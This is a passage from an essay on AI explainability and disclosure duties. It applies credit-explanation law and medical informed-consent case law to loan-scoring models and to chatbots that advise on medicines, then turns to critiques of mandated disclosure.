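Both arguments would be easier to defend if companies could avoid opaque models. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that they often can. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a model of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. The two models were about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida.

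A computer found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

(share of past cases misclassified) + *λ* × (number of rules)

The number *λ* sets the penalty for complexity. If *λ* is 0.01, the computer adds a rule only when it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Short models also reduce the risk of clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error on a form with 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. If a model uses only a defendant's age and number of offences, he can check both in a minute. Readable models can also help their makers. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1% in performance. The larger gains came from understanding the results well enough to find and correct problems in the data.

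Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid opaque models wherever a readable one performs as well. A weaker rule would require companies that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are at the same task. Under either rule, the bank would have to find out whether it needs opaque software to assess the woman's application. It may well not need it, because income, debts and missed payments are the kind of structured data that Rudin finds simple models handle well.

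But her ban applies only where a readable model is available to use instead, so it would not cover chatbots. Anyone who wants to keep chatbots off the market until developers can explain them needs another argument.

### One refusal, calculated

Suppose the bank uses a readable scorecard of a kind that Kim and Routledge discuss, a weighted sum:

*y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + *β*₃*x*₃

Each *x* is a fact about the applicant, measured against a typical applicant, and each *β* is a weight that the bank has estimated from past loans. A typical applicant scores 60, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 50. Every €1,000 of extra yearly income adds 2 points, every year by which the credit history falls short takes away 1.5, and every recent missed payment takes away 8. The woman earns €3,000 more than a typical applicant, her credit history is ten years shorter, and the bank's records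 show one missed payment. Her score is

60 + 6 − 15 − 8 = 43

Kim and Routledge would explain the model by listing its largest weights, and the decision by multiplying each weight by the applicant's own figure. The results can differ, as they do here, where a missed payment has the largest weight but the applicant's short credit history lowered her score more. The missed payment still matters, because without that deduction she would have scored 51 and got the loan. Knowing this, she can report the error if the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name.

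Now suppose the bank uses a neural network with several hundred inputs. It can delete the missed payment, run the network again and see whether the answer changes. The bank can collect this behavioural evidence without any mechanistic understanding. But the effect of each input now depends on the others, so many different small changes might reverse the refusal, and the bank would have to choose which to mention. The bank could also use software that ranks the inputs by importance, though researchers disagree about how far to trust such tools.

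### European data protection law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions if the law authorises them, if they are necessary for a contract with the person, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this meant an explanation of the person's own case or only a general description of the system.

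The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit assessments, had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and cited trade secrecy when she asked for more. The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value for each factor and a list of other scores from the same calculation.

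The judges held that people in her position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe, concisely and clearly, the procedure and principles it actually applied. A formula or a list of every step in the calculation would not be enough. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it may be appropriate to say how much different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

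The woman who wanted a van could use this ruling, since the software refused her without human review. The bank would have to tell her which data counted against her, and it could add that she would have qualified without the missed payment. It could do this easily with the scorecard. With the neural network, it would have to rely on what it had learned by changing the inputs, because nobody could understand the weights and a plausible made-up story would not describe the procedure it applied. The dispute in Vienna concerned a score calculated with a formula, so the ruling does not establish whether an explanation based on changing the inputs would be enough. But the judges tied the right to a person's ability to contest the decision, and she is no better able to contest it when the bank does not understand its software than when it keeps the workings secret.

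Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* concludes that companies can honour the right only with interpretable models, which would mean the bank should go back to using the scorecard.

### American credit notices

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants the specific, principal reasons. Lenders cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. An American bank would have to tell the woman something like "length of credit history" and "missed payment". It would not have to say how these affected her score or what would have changed the result, so she would learn less than in Europe.

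The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces these rules, applied them to complex algorithms in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* explains that lenders had to give precise reasons even if their models prevented them from identifying those reasons. A lender therefore could not use ignorance of its own method as a defence, and could not lawfully use a model for credit decisions if it could not find the reasons. Lenders that used other companies' models had the same duty, as JD Supra reported. A later CFPB circular (2023) told lenders not to rely on the checklist of reasons in the sample forms when those reasons did not fit the case.

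The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. But the circulars had only interpreted the Act and the regulation, which remain in force. The next day, the National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, published a paper on the "continued vitality" of the withdrawn guidance. A lender might now argue that its best guess at why an opaque model produced a refusal is good enough, but it would still have to persuade a court that a guess can count as the specific reason.

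### The EU's AI Act

Ankolekar points out in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that most medical AI falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR because a clinician formally makes the decision. Human oversight, which is meant to protect patients, may therefore weaken their legal claim to an explanation. This gap in coverage is narrower in lending because the Court of Justice held, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it.

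Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of these cases. It applies to decisions based on the output of AI systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness, even if an employee signs the decision. The person affected can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), calls the right essential for accountability and redress.

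If an employee had looked at the woman's score and confirmed the refusal, the bank could explain the system's role without understanding how the system produced the score, by saying that staff normally follow the score and that hers was too low. Article 86 does not make clear whether the main elements of the decision also include what produced the score. If they do not, the bank could comply and still leave her unable to find the mistaken record.

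It is also uncertain when the right takes effect. The Act originally set 2 August 2026, but the EU amended it in July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for other high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it may formally have applied since August 2026. But it depends on the category of high-risk systems, whose main rules are not yet in effect, so applicants cannot safely rely on it before December 2027.

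All these laws put the duty to explain on the company that makes the decision or produces the score. Dun & Bradstreet had to answer because it had rated the woman itself. A developer that only sells a bank a general-purpose model will usually owe the loan applicant nothing directly. But the developer still affects what the applicant can find out, because the bank can tell her little if it cannot record the model's inputs or rerun the model with different ones. Developers who sell models for such decisions should at least make both possible.

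### Human decision-makers

Loan officers and doctors also made judgements they could not fully explain, so critics object that a right to explanation holds software to a standard nobody applied to people.

Vredenburgh replies that the standard should be the same for people and programs. Her argument concerns powerful institutions, including those without computers, like Kafka's court. An institution owes people its rules and the reasons for them, so nobody has to reconstruct what an official was thinking. A bank that let its officers refuse applicants on a hunch would also be in the wrong. American credit law already requires lenders to give reasons whether a person or a program made the decision. The GDPR treats the two differently, and Article 22 would not have helped the woman if a loan officer had refused her without using a score.

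There are grounds for asking somewhat more of software than of people. A fault in a bank's model may affect everyone who applies, not only the customers of one prejudiced officer. The bank can also run the model again with one detail changed, which it cannot do with an officer who remembers the case. Vredenburgh thinks the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, partly because computer scientists have made explanations easy to produce. That reason depends on the explanations being accurate, and Rudin argues that explanations of opaque models often are not.

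Holding people and machines to one standard can also count against a right to explanation. In the Journal of Business Ethics (2026), Cordasco and Véliz argue that an explanation helps people defend their interests only if it is true and others can check it. Some decision-makers cannot set all their criteria in advance, because they discover what matters as they go. A theatre director casting a play may be one, and she would probably cast it worse if she had to use criteria that she could state and others could verify. Cordasco and Véliz find a similar conflict in AI systems, and conclude that people's interest in defending their interests cannot by itself support a general right to explanation. When people do have a claim to a full explanation, it rests on legality, fairness or trust. *No right to an explanation* goes further, arguing that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation,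 there is no such right.

People who are refused a loan have a stronger claim to reasons than most. Banks can state their lending criteria in advance, and have done so for decades. The decision must also be both fair and legal, since lenders may not discriminate. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* proposes judging systems by their outcomes where explanations are impossible to extract. That could reveal that a bank refuses too many women, but it would not tell a particular woman that the bank had counted somebody else's missed payment against her.

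### Advice from a chatbot

None of these laws gives much to the person who asked a chatbot about two medicines, because the chatbot didn't refuse them anything or make a decision about them. Article 22 applies only to decisions, Article 86 only to decisions based on a listed high-risk system, and the American notices only to credit. Vredenburgh's argument doesn't fit either, because the person can close the chatbot and call a pharmacist. Kim and Routledge's argument comes closest, since it would let the person ask what the developer later did with the conversation, such as using it for training or advertising. The developer could answer from its records, but that answer would not explain why the chatbot said yes.

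A person who asks a chatbot about their medicines is free to ignore the answer, whereas a loan applicant has no say in how the lender uses their credit score. This difference remains even if advice can settle a matter as firmly as a decision does, because many people will do whatever the chatbot suggests, much as a lender follows a credit score. The chatbot user's freedom is limited by not knowing whether the answer is right.

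Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, offer a better reason to extend the view to advice. They assume that AI systems will outperform doctors, and argue that doctors will then have a duty to follow their advice. If those systems are opaque, doctors and patients will lose the shared decision-making that Holm wanted to protect.

That is a good argument for giving reasons along with advice, but the reasons need not be the model's own. The woman refused a loan needs to know the bank's actual reason, because that is what she has to contest. The person with the medicines needs a sound reason to think the combination is safe or dangerous, and a passage from the leaflet will do even if it played no part in the chatbot's answer. A developer can therefore meet much of this need by having the chatbot point to sources that people can check. The developer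 must not let people believe that the chatbot consulted those sources if it did not, since they would trust the answer more than it deserves.

A deployer can also use a chatbot to make decisions. If the bank gave the woman's application and bank statements to a language model and asked whether to lend, the reply would become a decision about her once the bank acted on it. The model would readily give a reason, but the bank could not vouch that it was the real one. The demand to use another method is reasonable here because a better one exists. The bank could have the model copy figures from her documents, show her those figures so she can correct them, and leave the decision to the scorecard.

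## The view that the ignorance itself must be disclosed

The bank can go back to its scorecard, but the developer of a chatbot has no readable model to fall back on, so it cannot give the person with the two medicines the real reason for the answer. Another view of what developers owe holds that the developer must tell that person it does not know the reason.

A statement of ignorance is an explicit statement that nobody knows a particular thing about a product. The case for requiring one starts from medical consent. A patient who agrees to an operation accepts its risks only if she has heard what matters to her decision. That may include the fact that nobody knows how the treatment works, or what it might do to someone like her. The doctor knows about these gaps and she does not, so the doctor should tell her. Developers know about similar gaps in what is known about their products, so they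 should tell their users.

A developer could meet this demand without withdrawing a useful product. But the argument assumes that people need to hear about ignorance as well as risks. Court decisions since the 1950s about what patients need to hear only partly support that assumption.

### What doctors must tell patients

Martin Salgo woke with paralysed legs after doctors at Stanford injected dye into his aorta to look for a blockage. He said nobody had warned him of the danger. A jury awarded him damages, and on appeal, in *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees* (1957), the judges wrote that a doctor must not withhold facts a patient needs to give intelligent consent. Doctors already had to reveal the nature of a procedure, since operating on someone without permission is battery. LSU Law's *Informed Consent* describes Salgo's case as apparently the first in which a court recognised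 that doctors might also be liable for withholding other information.

In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave an influential account of which facts a patient needs. A surgeon had operated on the spine of a 19-year-old clerk without telling him that about one such operation in a hundred leads to paralysis. The young man fell from his hospital bed the next day and lost the use of his legs. The judges held that doctors must disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant. Whether a risk is material depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, so even a very small chance of death may count. Doctors must also describe the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment.

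The same court found in *Henderson v. Milobsky* (1978) that a dentist who had not mentioned permanent numbness had no duty to do so. He had seen three to five cases of numbness, all temporary, in more than 100,000 extractions. The judges put the risk of temporary numbness at one in 20,000 at most.

The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who was small and had diabetes, faced a 9 to 10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this because the chance of grave injury to the baby was much lower, and because she thought most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the boy has cerebral palsy because he went without oxygen. The judges held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable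 alternatives. A risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would attach significance to it. The judges added that percentages alone cannot determine whether a risk is material. The obstetrician's reason for not mentioning the risk was good evidence that it was material, because she expected that knowing about it would change women's decisions.

According to Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, about half of American states judge a doctor's disclosure by what patients need to know. The others judge it by what a reasonable doctor would customarily disclose. Under either standard, patients who sue must normally show that the undisclosed risk occurred and that disclosure would have changed their decision.

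### Mechanism and risk

None of these tests requires a doctor to explain how a treatment works in the body. The nature of a treatment is what the doctor proposes to do, such as removing part of a vertebra, and a patient can understand that without knowing the biology. The judges in Canterbury's case noted that a doctor need not give patients a short course in medicine.

Cohen, a professor at Harvard Law School, doubts that a doctor must tell patients when an AI system's reasoning is beyond human explanation. He points out that doctors recommend aspirin without telling patients that they don't know how it works, and nobody regards this as a breach of informed consent. Vane explained how aspirin works in 1971, but lithium, whose mechanism is still unclear, would support the same argument.

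A patient starting lithium needs to know that it can damage the kidneys and thyroid, and that the gap between a helpful dose and a poisonous one is small. Psychiatrists know this from more than seventy years of use. Telling her that the mechanism is unknown adds little of practical value. A treatment introduced last year has no such history, so if its mechanism is also unknown, doctors lack both of the usual ways to foresee harm. Ignorance of a mechanism is therefore most likely to be material when experience is short, as it is with AI models, which developers change every few months.

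A developer's ignorance of how its model works matters to users mainly because it implies that the developer does not know all the ways the model may fail. The strongest reason to disclose that ignorance is therefore that the developer cannot list the risks. North Carolina's courts have had to decide whether doctors must disclose a similar ignorance of risks.

### A steel coil in an artery

In May 1979 a disruptive customer shot Michael Estrada in the knee at the Chapel Hill tavern where Estrada worked. A month later he had a weak spot in the wall of an artery in his leg. Surgeons could repair it with conventional surgery, or radiologists could block the artery upstream with a small steel coil. The surgeons discussed both with him and he chose the coil. Within an hour he was in severe pain because too little blood was reaching his lower leg. The surgeons operated for 16 hours but could not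 save the lower leg.

Estrada argued that the hospital staff should have told him the coil was experimental. The evidence suggested that they knew very little about its risks in leg arteries. They could point to one medical article and one radiologist, who had apparently done the procedure once before. Doctors had used coils elsewhere in the body with low risk, but leg arteries were small and hard to reach.

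In Estrada v. Jaques (1984), the North Carolina Court of Appeals held that a doctor who offers an experimental procedure must tell the patient that it is experimental. The judges reasoned that the usual risks of such a procedure remain unknown until it becomes established. In their view, if doctors must disclose known risks, they must also disclose their uncertainty about the risks of a new procedure, as well as any risks they can predict. The court ruled only that a judge had been wrong to dismiss Estrada's claim before trial, and did not decide whether he should win.

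His choice shows how silence about unknown risks can mislead. The surgeons had told him all the known dangers of conventional surgery, but about the coil they had said only that it might not work. With one long list of dangers and one almost empty one, the option that doctors understood less looked safer. The person with the two medicines may make the same mistake, because the leaflet in the box lists dozens of side effects and warnings while the chatbot gives a short, confident yes.

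The court returned to the question in *Osburn v. Danek Medical, Inc.* (1999). Gregory Osburn's surgeon, Keith Maxwell, implanted a plate-and-screw device in his spine in 1990 and a different one in 1992. After four operations, Osburn was still in pain. At the trial, his lawyer asked the judge to tell the jury that doctors have a duty to inform patients when a procedure is experimental. The judge refused and instead told the jurors they could find Maxwell negligent if the customary practice of orthopaedic surgeons would have required him to tell Osburn the procedure was experimental, and they found no negligence.

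Two of the three appeal judges approved. They called Estrada's case "a limited holding" that depended on its circumstances, particularly the doctors' admission in their pleadings that the procedure was experimental. They said the state's consent statute ties disclosure to professional practice, and that only lawmakers could change that. Judge McGee dissented. She read the earlier decision as creating a general duty and thought Osburn should have a new trial. The North Carolina Supreme Court (2000) upheld the majority's decision without giving reasons.

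McGee's reading fits the wording of the 1984 decision better, since the decision refers to any health care provider who offers an experimental procedure. But the majority's view prevailed, and it shows the weakness of letting a profession set its own duty. Under that view, surgeons don't have to tell patients that a device is experimental if no other surgeon does. A similar rule for AI would let developers escape the duty by all keeping quiet. The majority's limit applies only in North Carolina, and judges elsewhere have gone further. McGee cited a federal appeals court that said patients "must always be fully informed of the experimental nature of the treatment".

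### Experiments on volunteers

Research participants are entitled to hear more than patients. In 1961 Walter Halushka, a student at the University of Saskatchewan, agreed to test a drug for $50. Researchers told him the test was safe and that they had done it many times. The drug was a new anaesthetic they had no experience with, and they did not tell him that they would push a tube through a vein into his heart. His heart stopped. Doctors revived him, but he was unconscious for four days. In Halushka v. University of Saskatchewan (1965), the appeal judges held that a research subject is entitled to "full and frank disclosure of all the facts, probabilities and opinions" that a reasonable person would consider. Doctors may sometimes keep alarming details from a patient for the patient's own good. The judges did not allow this in research, because the subject does not need the experiment.

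This decision supports a duty to disclose ignorance, because the researchers' lack of experience with the drug was one of the facts they should have revealed. But they had also falsely reassured Halushka, so it is less clear what the judges would have decided if the researchers had only kept quiet.

In American research funded by the federal government, researchers must always tell participants about the risks they can reasonably foresee (45 CFR 46.116). Where appropriate, they must also say that a procedure may involve risks that are currently unforeseeable. If they make significant new findings that might affect a participant's willingness to continue, they must share them.

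In *Whitlock v. Duke University* (1986), a federal judge considered what researchers owe volunteers when a risk is unforeseen. Leonard Whitlock, a professional diver, took part in an experiment in which researchers raised the pressure in a chamber to simulate a record dive of 2,250 feet. He later claimed that it had caused permanent brain damage. The consent form listed death and disability among the risks of decompression, and stated that the research was experimental and that there might be unknown risks. The judge held that researchers owe a volunteer more information than doctors owe a patient, but only about reasonably foreseeable risks. The head of the laboratory said that about 240 earlier deep dives with similar gases had produced no evidence of such injuries. Whitlock's lawyers offered no expert evidence to contradict him, and Whitlock lost the case.

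By the rule of three, those 240 dives without brain damage are still compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 3/240, or one in 80, assuming the dives were all alike and each involved one diver. That is higher than the one in 100 risk that the surgeon should have disclosed in Canterbury's case. Even this bound may have been too optimistic, because Whitlock's dive was deeper than any before it. The dentist in Henderson's case had seen no permanent numbness in 100,000 extractions, which puts the upper bound at about three in 100,000. He therefore had a far better reason not to mention the harm, although nobody had seen it in either case.

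### Doctors who use machine learning

Lawyers and philosophers have already argued about whether doctors must tell patients that they used machine learning. In Cohen's example, a doctor recommends surgery for prostate cancer and explains its risks, but does not mention that software suggested it after analysing the patient's records. Cohen thinks the doctor has probably done nothing wrong under American law. The doctor's advice may also reflect journal articles, half-remembered lectures and her last thirty patients, and no court expects her to list them.

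Cohen then compares the AI system to a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that answers questions at random. If a doctor had consulted one, any reasonable patient would want to know, and she can no more explain an opaque system than the toy. But she may have good grounds for believing that the system works, just as she trusts an approved drug whose trials she has never read. This suggests a rule that doctors must disclose their reliance on a system when they lack such grounds. Cohen finds the rule interesting but roundabout, because lawmakers who want AI systems to be properly tested could require the testing directly.

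Some court decisions Cohen discusses come close to a duty to disclose ignorance of a tool. A Connecticut court held that a patient would reasonably want to know that her dentist was using unfamiliar equipment in an office that was not ready for business. In Utah, a child died soon after a ventilator failed. The hospital had the machine only for a sales demonstration, and the court held that a hospital has its own duty to obtain consent before it authorises the use of unfamiliar equipment. Other courts have not followed the Utah decision, and most have refused to make doctors disclose their own inexperience. Cohen concludes that the sceptics probably have the stronger case. He thinks a claim is more plausible if the AI system is opaque, if it largely determines the decision, or if the hospital uses it to save money. A doctor who gave a false answer when a patient asked about AI might also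 be liable.

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, reaches a firmer conclusion on moral grounds. Hatherley, one of the philosophers who replied to London on accuracy, rejects the argument that AI use is material because many patients would change their minds if they knew. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment from a gay doctor, but doctors would not therefore owe them that information. He also argues that it is irrational to avoid a system that outperforms humans, and the legal test concerns reasonable patients.

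His other main argument is that disclosure is the wrong remedy. If a system is unreliable, the hospital should restrict it or stop using it, and asking patients to accept the risk moves responsibility away from hospitals, regulators and developers. Revealing that a recommendation came from a machine also does not enable a doctor to explain it.

Cohen and Hatherley largely agree about ordinary systems that give a doctor one more piece of information. They differ over systems that are opaque or that in practice make the decision. Cohen thinks patients might have a legal claim to know about these, while Hatherley thinks doctors should not use them that way.

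Estrada's case is a problem for Hatherley's argument. The judges objected to what the surgeons had not disclosed. They did not want to prevent medical innovation, and it can be reasonable to offer a procedure before anyone knows all its risks. A hospital can likewise reduce the risks of an AI system as far as possible and still tell patients what remains uncertain. Patients who know that a doctor cannot explain a recommendation can also act on that knowledge, for example by asking for a second opinion.

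Hatherley limits his argument to systems that advise a clinician and do not change after release. The argument depends largely on the clinician's judgement, because she can discount a bad suggestion before it reaches the patient. Nobody does this for a person who asks a chatbot about two medicines. Even if Hatherley is right about doctors, developers might still owe their users an admission that they do not understand their models.

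His worry about responsibility does carry over to developers. He fears that developers and hospitals will use disclosure to avoid responsibility, reasoning that patients who knew about the risk accepted it. London has expressed a similar concern. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) calls for a clearer separation between respecting patients' choices and the duties to benefit them and treat them justly. Disclosing ignorance should therefore add to a developer's duties without reducing the others. A developer that could have found a fault with an ordinary test should still be held responsible, even if it told users that faults were possible.

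Recent writing favours more disclosure than either Cohen or Hatherley would require. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a 2026 review, finds that existing consent law can deal with AI but that patients may need more detail while its use is experimental or transitional. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, the EU's AI Act has required since August 2026 that patients know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, and Italian law requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care. People who open a chatbot usually know already that it is an AI. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* comes closer to recommending that ignorance be disclosed, since it advises clinicians to explain "the uncertainty that remains".

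### Patient, research subject or customer

All of this law concerns patients and volunteers, and most people who use chatbots are neither. A doctor examines a patient, recommends a treatment and often performs it on the patient's body. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot usually doesn't know the user, whose request may be as minor as asking for a recipe.

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes chatbots in Ghana that ask people about their symptoms and advise them whether to seek care, with no clinician involved. For some users, these chatbots may be the main way they decide whether to see a doctor. Brown and Yamoah object that such users may be unable to tell how confident the system is, what it does not know or how to challenge its answer. A company that offers this service does part of a doctor's work, so it should arguably tell its users at least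 as much as a doctor tells patients.

The comparison with research subjects is partly apt, because developers learn from how people use their products. A company may give two versions of a model to different groups of users and compare the results. In 2012 Facebook altered the posts that 689,003 people saw, to find out whether this changed the mood of their own posts. Many people were outraged when they learned of this in 2014, because the company had relied on its general terms of use for consent. But American research rules apply mainly to work that the government funds or conducts, and they define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company that compares two versions only to improve its product may meet neither condition.

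Most users also want something for themselves. Halushka and Whitlock took part in experiments that offered them no medical benefit, whereas the person with the two medicines wants an answer, much as Estrada wanted his leg treated. A chatbot user is therefore more like a patient receiving a new treatment than a laboratory volunteer. The comparison with Halushka fits when a company changes its service to study its users, because they gain nothing from the change and do not know about it.

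In law, the ordinary user is a customer. Customers have traditionally had to look after themselves more than patients have, but sellers may not mislead them, and European consumer law forbids traders to omit material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. The question of what is material therefore arises for customers too. A user who asks for a recipe needs no warning about neural networks, but one who is about to take two tablets based on the answer depends on it much as a patient depends on a doctor's advice. The reasons behind consent law apply to that user even where consent law doesn't cover them.

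### When nobody knows the probability

People can need to know about a gap in the evidence even when no one can give them an exact figure. Canterbury's test seems to leave out this kind of ignorance because it combines the chance of harm with its severity, and a developer that cannot say how often its chatbot makes dangerous mistakes about medicines has no probability to disclose.

Suppose the person with the two medicines can follow the chatbot's answer or ring a pharmacist, who will get it right. Let *c* be the cost of the call in time and trouble, *H* the harm from following a dangerous answer, and *p* the unknown chance that the answer is dangerous. Ringing is worthwhile if the expected harm is greater than the cost of the call:

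*p* × *H* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*H*

If the call costs the equivalent of €5 and the harm is equivalent to €20,000, the person should ring whenever *p* exceeds one in 4,000. If the developer has run 3,000 tests on such questions without a failure, *p* could still be anywhere from zero to about one in 1,000. The threshold lies inside this range, so the right decision depends on a value nobody knows, and a reasonable person would want to be told that.

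The same ignorance can be immaterial to someone else. If the nearest pharmacist is an hour away and asking would cost the equivalent of €50, the threshold rises to one in 400, which is above the whole range, so the person can follow the chatbot whatever the true figure is. Better evidence can also make the ignorance immaterial. After 30,000 clean tests the upper bound would be one in 10,000, and even the person with a pharmacist down the road could follow the chatbot without asking. The judges in Henderson's case considered similar factors when they listed the need for treatment alongside the likelihood and seriousness of harm.

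The calculation works only for harms that somebody has thought to test for, because there are no tests and no value of *H* for failures that nobody has imagined. If that sort of ignorance were always material, makers would have to disclose it for every new product. A developer needs a more specific reason to speak, as Estrada's surgeons had. They knew that coils had worked elsewhere in the body, and that leg arteries were smaller and harder to reach. A developer is in the same position if it has tested a model on questions about single medicines but not on combinations, or in English but not in Polish. It knows which uses it hasn't tested, and it can tell users who are about to try them.

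Developers also have to disclose that they do not understand why their model does what it does, because people expect the maker of a computer program to know this, whereas nobody expects a psychiatrist to have designed lithium. A user who assumes that programmers wrote a chatbot's rules about drug interactions will trust it for a bad reason, and the developer could correct that assumption in one sentence.

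### Warnings about everything

Many chatbots already display a warning that they can make mistakes. A lawyer might propose adding that the model may also have unknown risks, as Duke's consent form said of the dive. The objection to this kind of warning is that it would be true of anything.

Suppose a user wants to judge whether a chatbot is unsafe for questions about medicines. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the effect of seeing a warning:

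odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if unsafe ÷ chance of a warning if safe)

If every developer prints the same warning whatever its tests have found, a dangerous chatbot is as likely to carry the warning as a safe one, so the warning doesn't help users tell them apart. Someone who thought all chatbots were reliable may still learn something from it, but only the first time they read it.

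Before the dive, Whitlock asked another diver about two men who had taken part in earlier experiments. According to Whitlock, the diver replied that their problems came from stress and personal difficulties. Whitlock had made well over a thousand dives and already knew that deep diving might hold surprises. He wanted to know what had happened to the earlier participants and how sure the researchers were about the cause, which suggests that this information would have been more useful to him than a form with a general warning.

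A statement of ignorance is informative if a developer with better evidence could not honestly make it. One example is "We have not tested this model on combinations of medicines." Another is "We cannot check whether the reason given is the one that produced the answer", as long as that remains true. Such statements also give developers a reason to do the missing work, since they can remove the statements once it is done.

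These statements go out of date. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, point out that when a medical system goes on learning after release, a returning patient may receive a different treatment from the one she agreed to. The same can happen to a chatbot user when a developer replaces the model but keeps the name and interface. The American research rule on new findings offers a remedy. A developer that discovers its model has been giving wrong answers about a common combination of medicines should use the chatbot itself to tell people who ask such questions, because they are unlikely to see a correction to the system card.

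## The view that outside examiners should be told, because users cannot use the information

A developer could warn a user who asks in the chat about taking two medicines together that it has not tested the model on combinations. The user would still have to read the warning, understand it and act on it. Some critics of disclosure expect most people to fail at one of these steps. They want developers to give the information to outsiders who have the skill and time to examine the product, and who can press for changes that also protect people who never read warnings.

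### The failure of mandated disclosure

The American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that the notices the law requires companies to give customers seldom inform people or improve their decisions, and often harm the people they are meant to help. In a summary of their later book, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

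They think everyone involved contributes to the failure. Lawmakers like disclosure because it costs the state little and few people oppose it. Companies write the notices, and they have more reason to satisfy the law than to be understood. Customers then have to notice the information, understand it, remember it and apply it to their own case. If 70% of people managed each step, independently of the others, only about 24% (0.7⁴) would manage all four.

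Notices also compete with one another. McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated that an American internet user visits 1,462 websites a year. At ten minutes for each privacy policy, reading them all would take

1,462 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 244 hours

or about six working weeks. People sensibly don't try. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to the sites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. AI developers already publish more than most users will ever read. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) spends more than 60 pages on misalignment alone, meaning the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

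Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, tell policymakers to decide which problems need regulation and then look for a response that would help. Their critics think they go too far. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that they ignore many situations where disclosure seems to work. Bubb, in *TMI?*, considers the best way to design disclosure an open question.

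A favourite example of successful disclosure is the hygiene grade that Los Angeles restaurants have had to display since 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003) reported that the grades reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) rechecked the result with better data and found that it did not hold up. A huge salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California just before the grades were introduced, and admissions also fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Even if the grades do work, diners do not have to judge the kitchen themselves, because an inspector does that and gives them a single letter.

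### Trust that somebody can check

The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill came to doubt disclosure by asking what consent is for. In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), they criticise the habit of treating information as a substance that passes from doctor to patient, as if the doctor's job ended once she had handed it over. They see consent as communication between two people, which succeeds only if the doctor is truthful and says something relevant in terms this patient can follow. A long form can list every risk without communicating any of them to the person who signs it.

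On Manson and O'Neill's account, a patient who consents waives a rule that would otherwise forbid what the doctor is about to do, such as the rule against cutting people open. To do that, she needs to know what she is permitting, which is much less than everything known about it. A person who asks a chatbot about two medicines permits hardly anything, because the developer will not do anything to their body. That person is trusting the answer, so what Manson and O'Neill write about trust applies more directly than what they write about consent.

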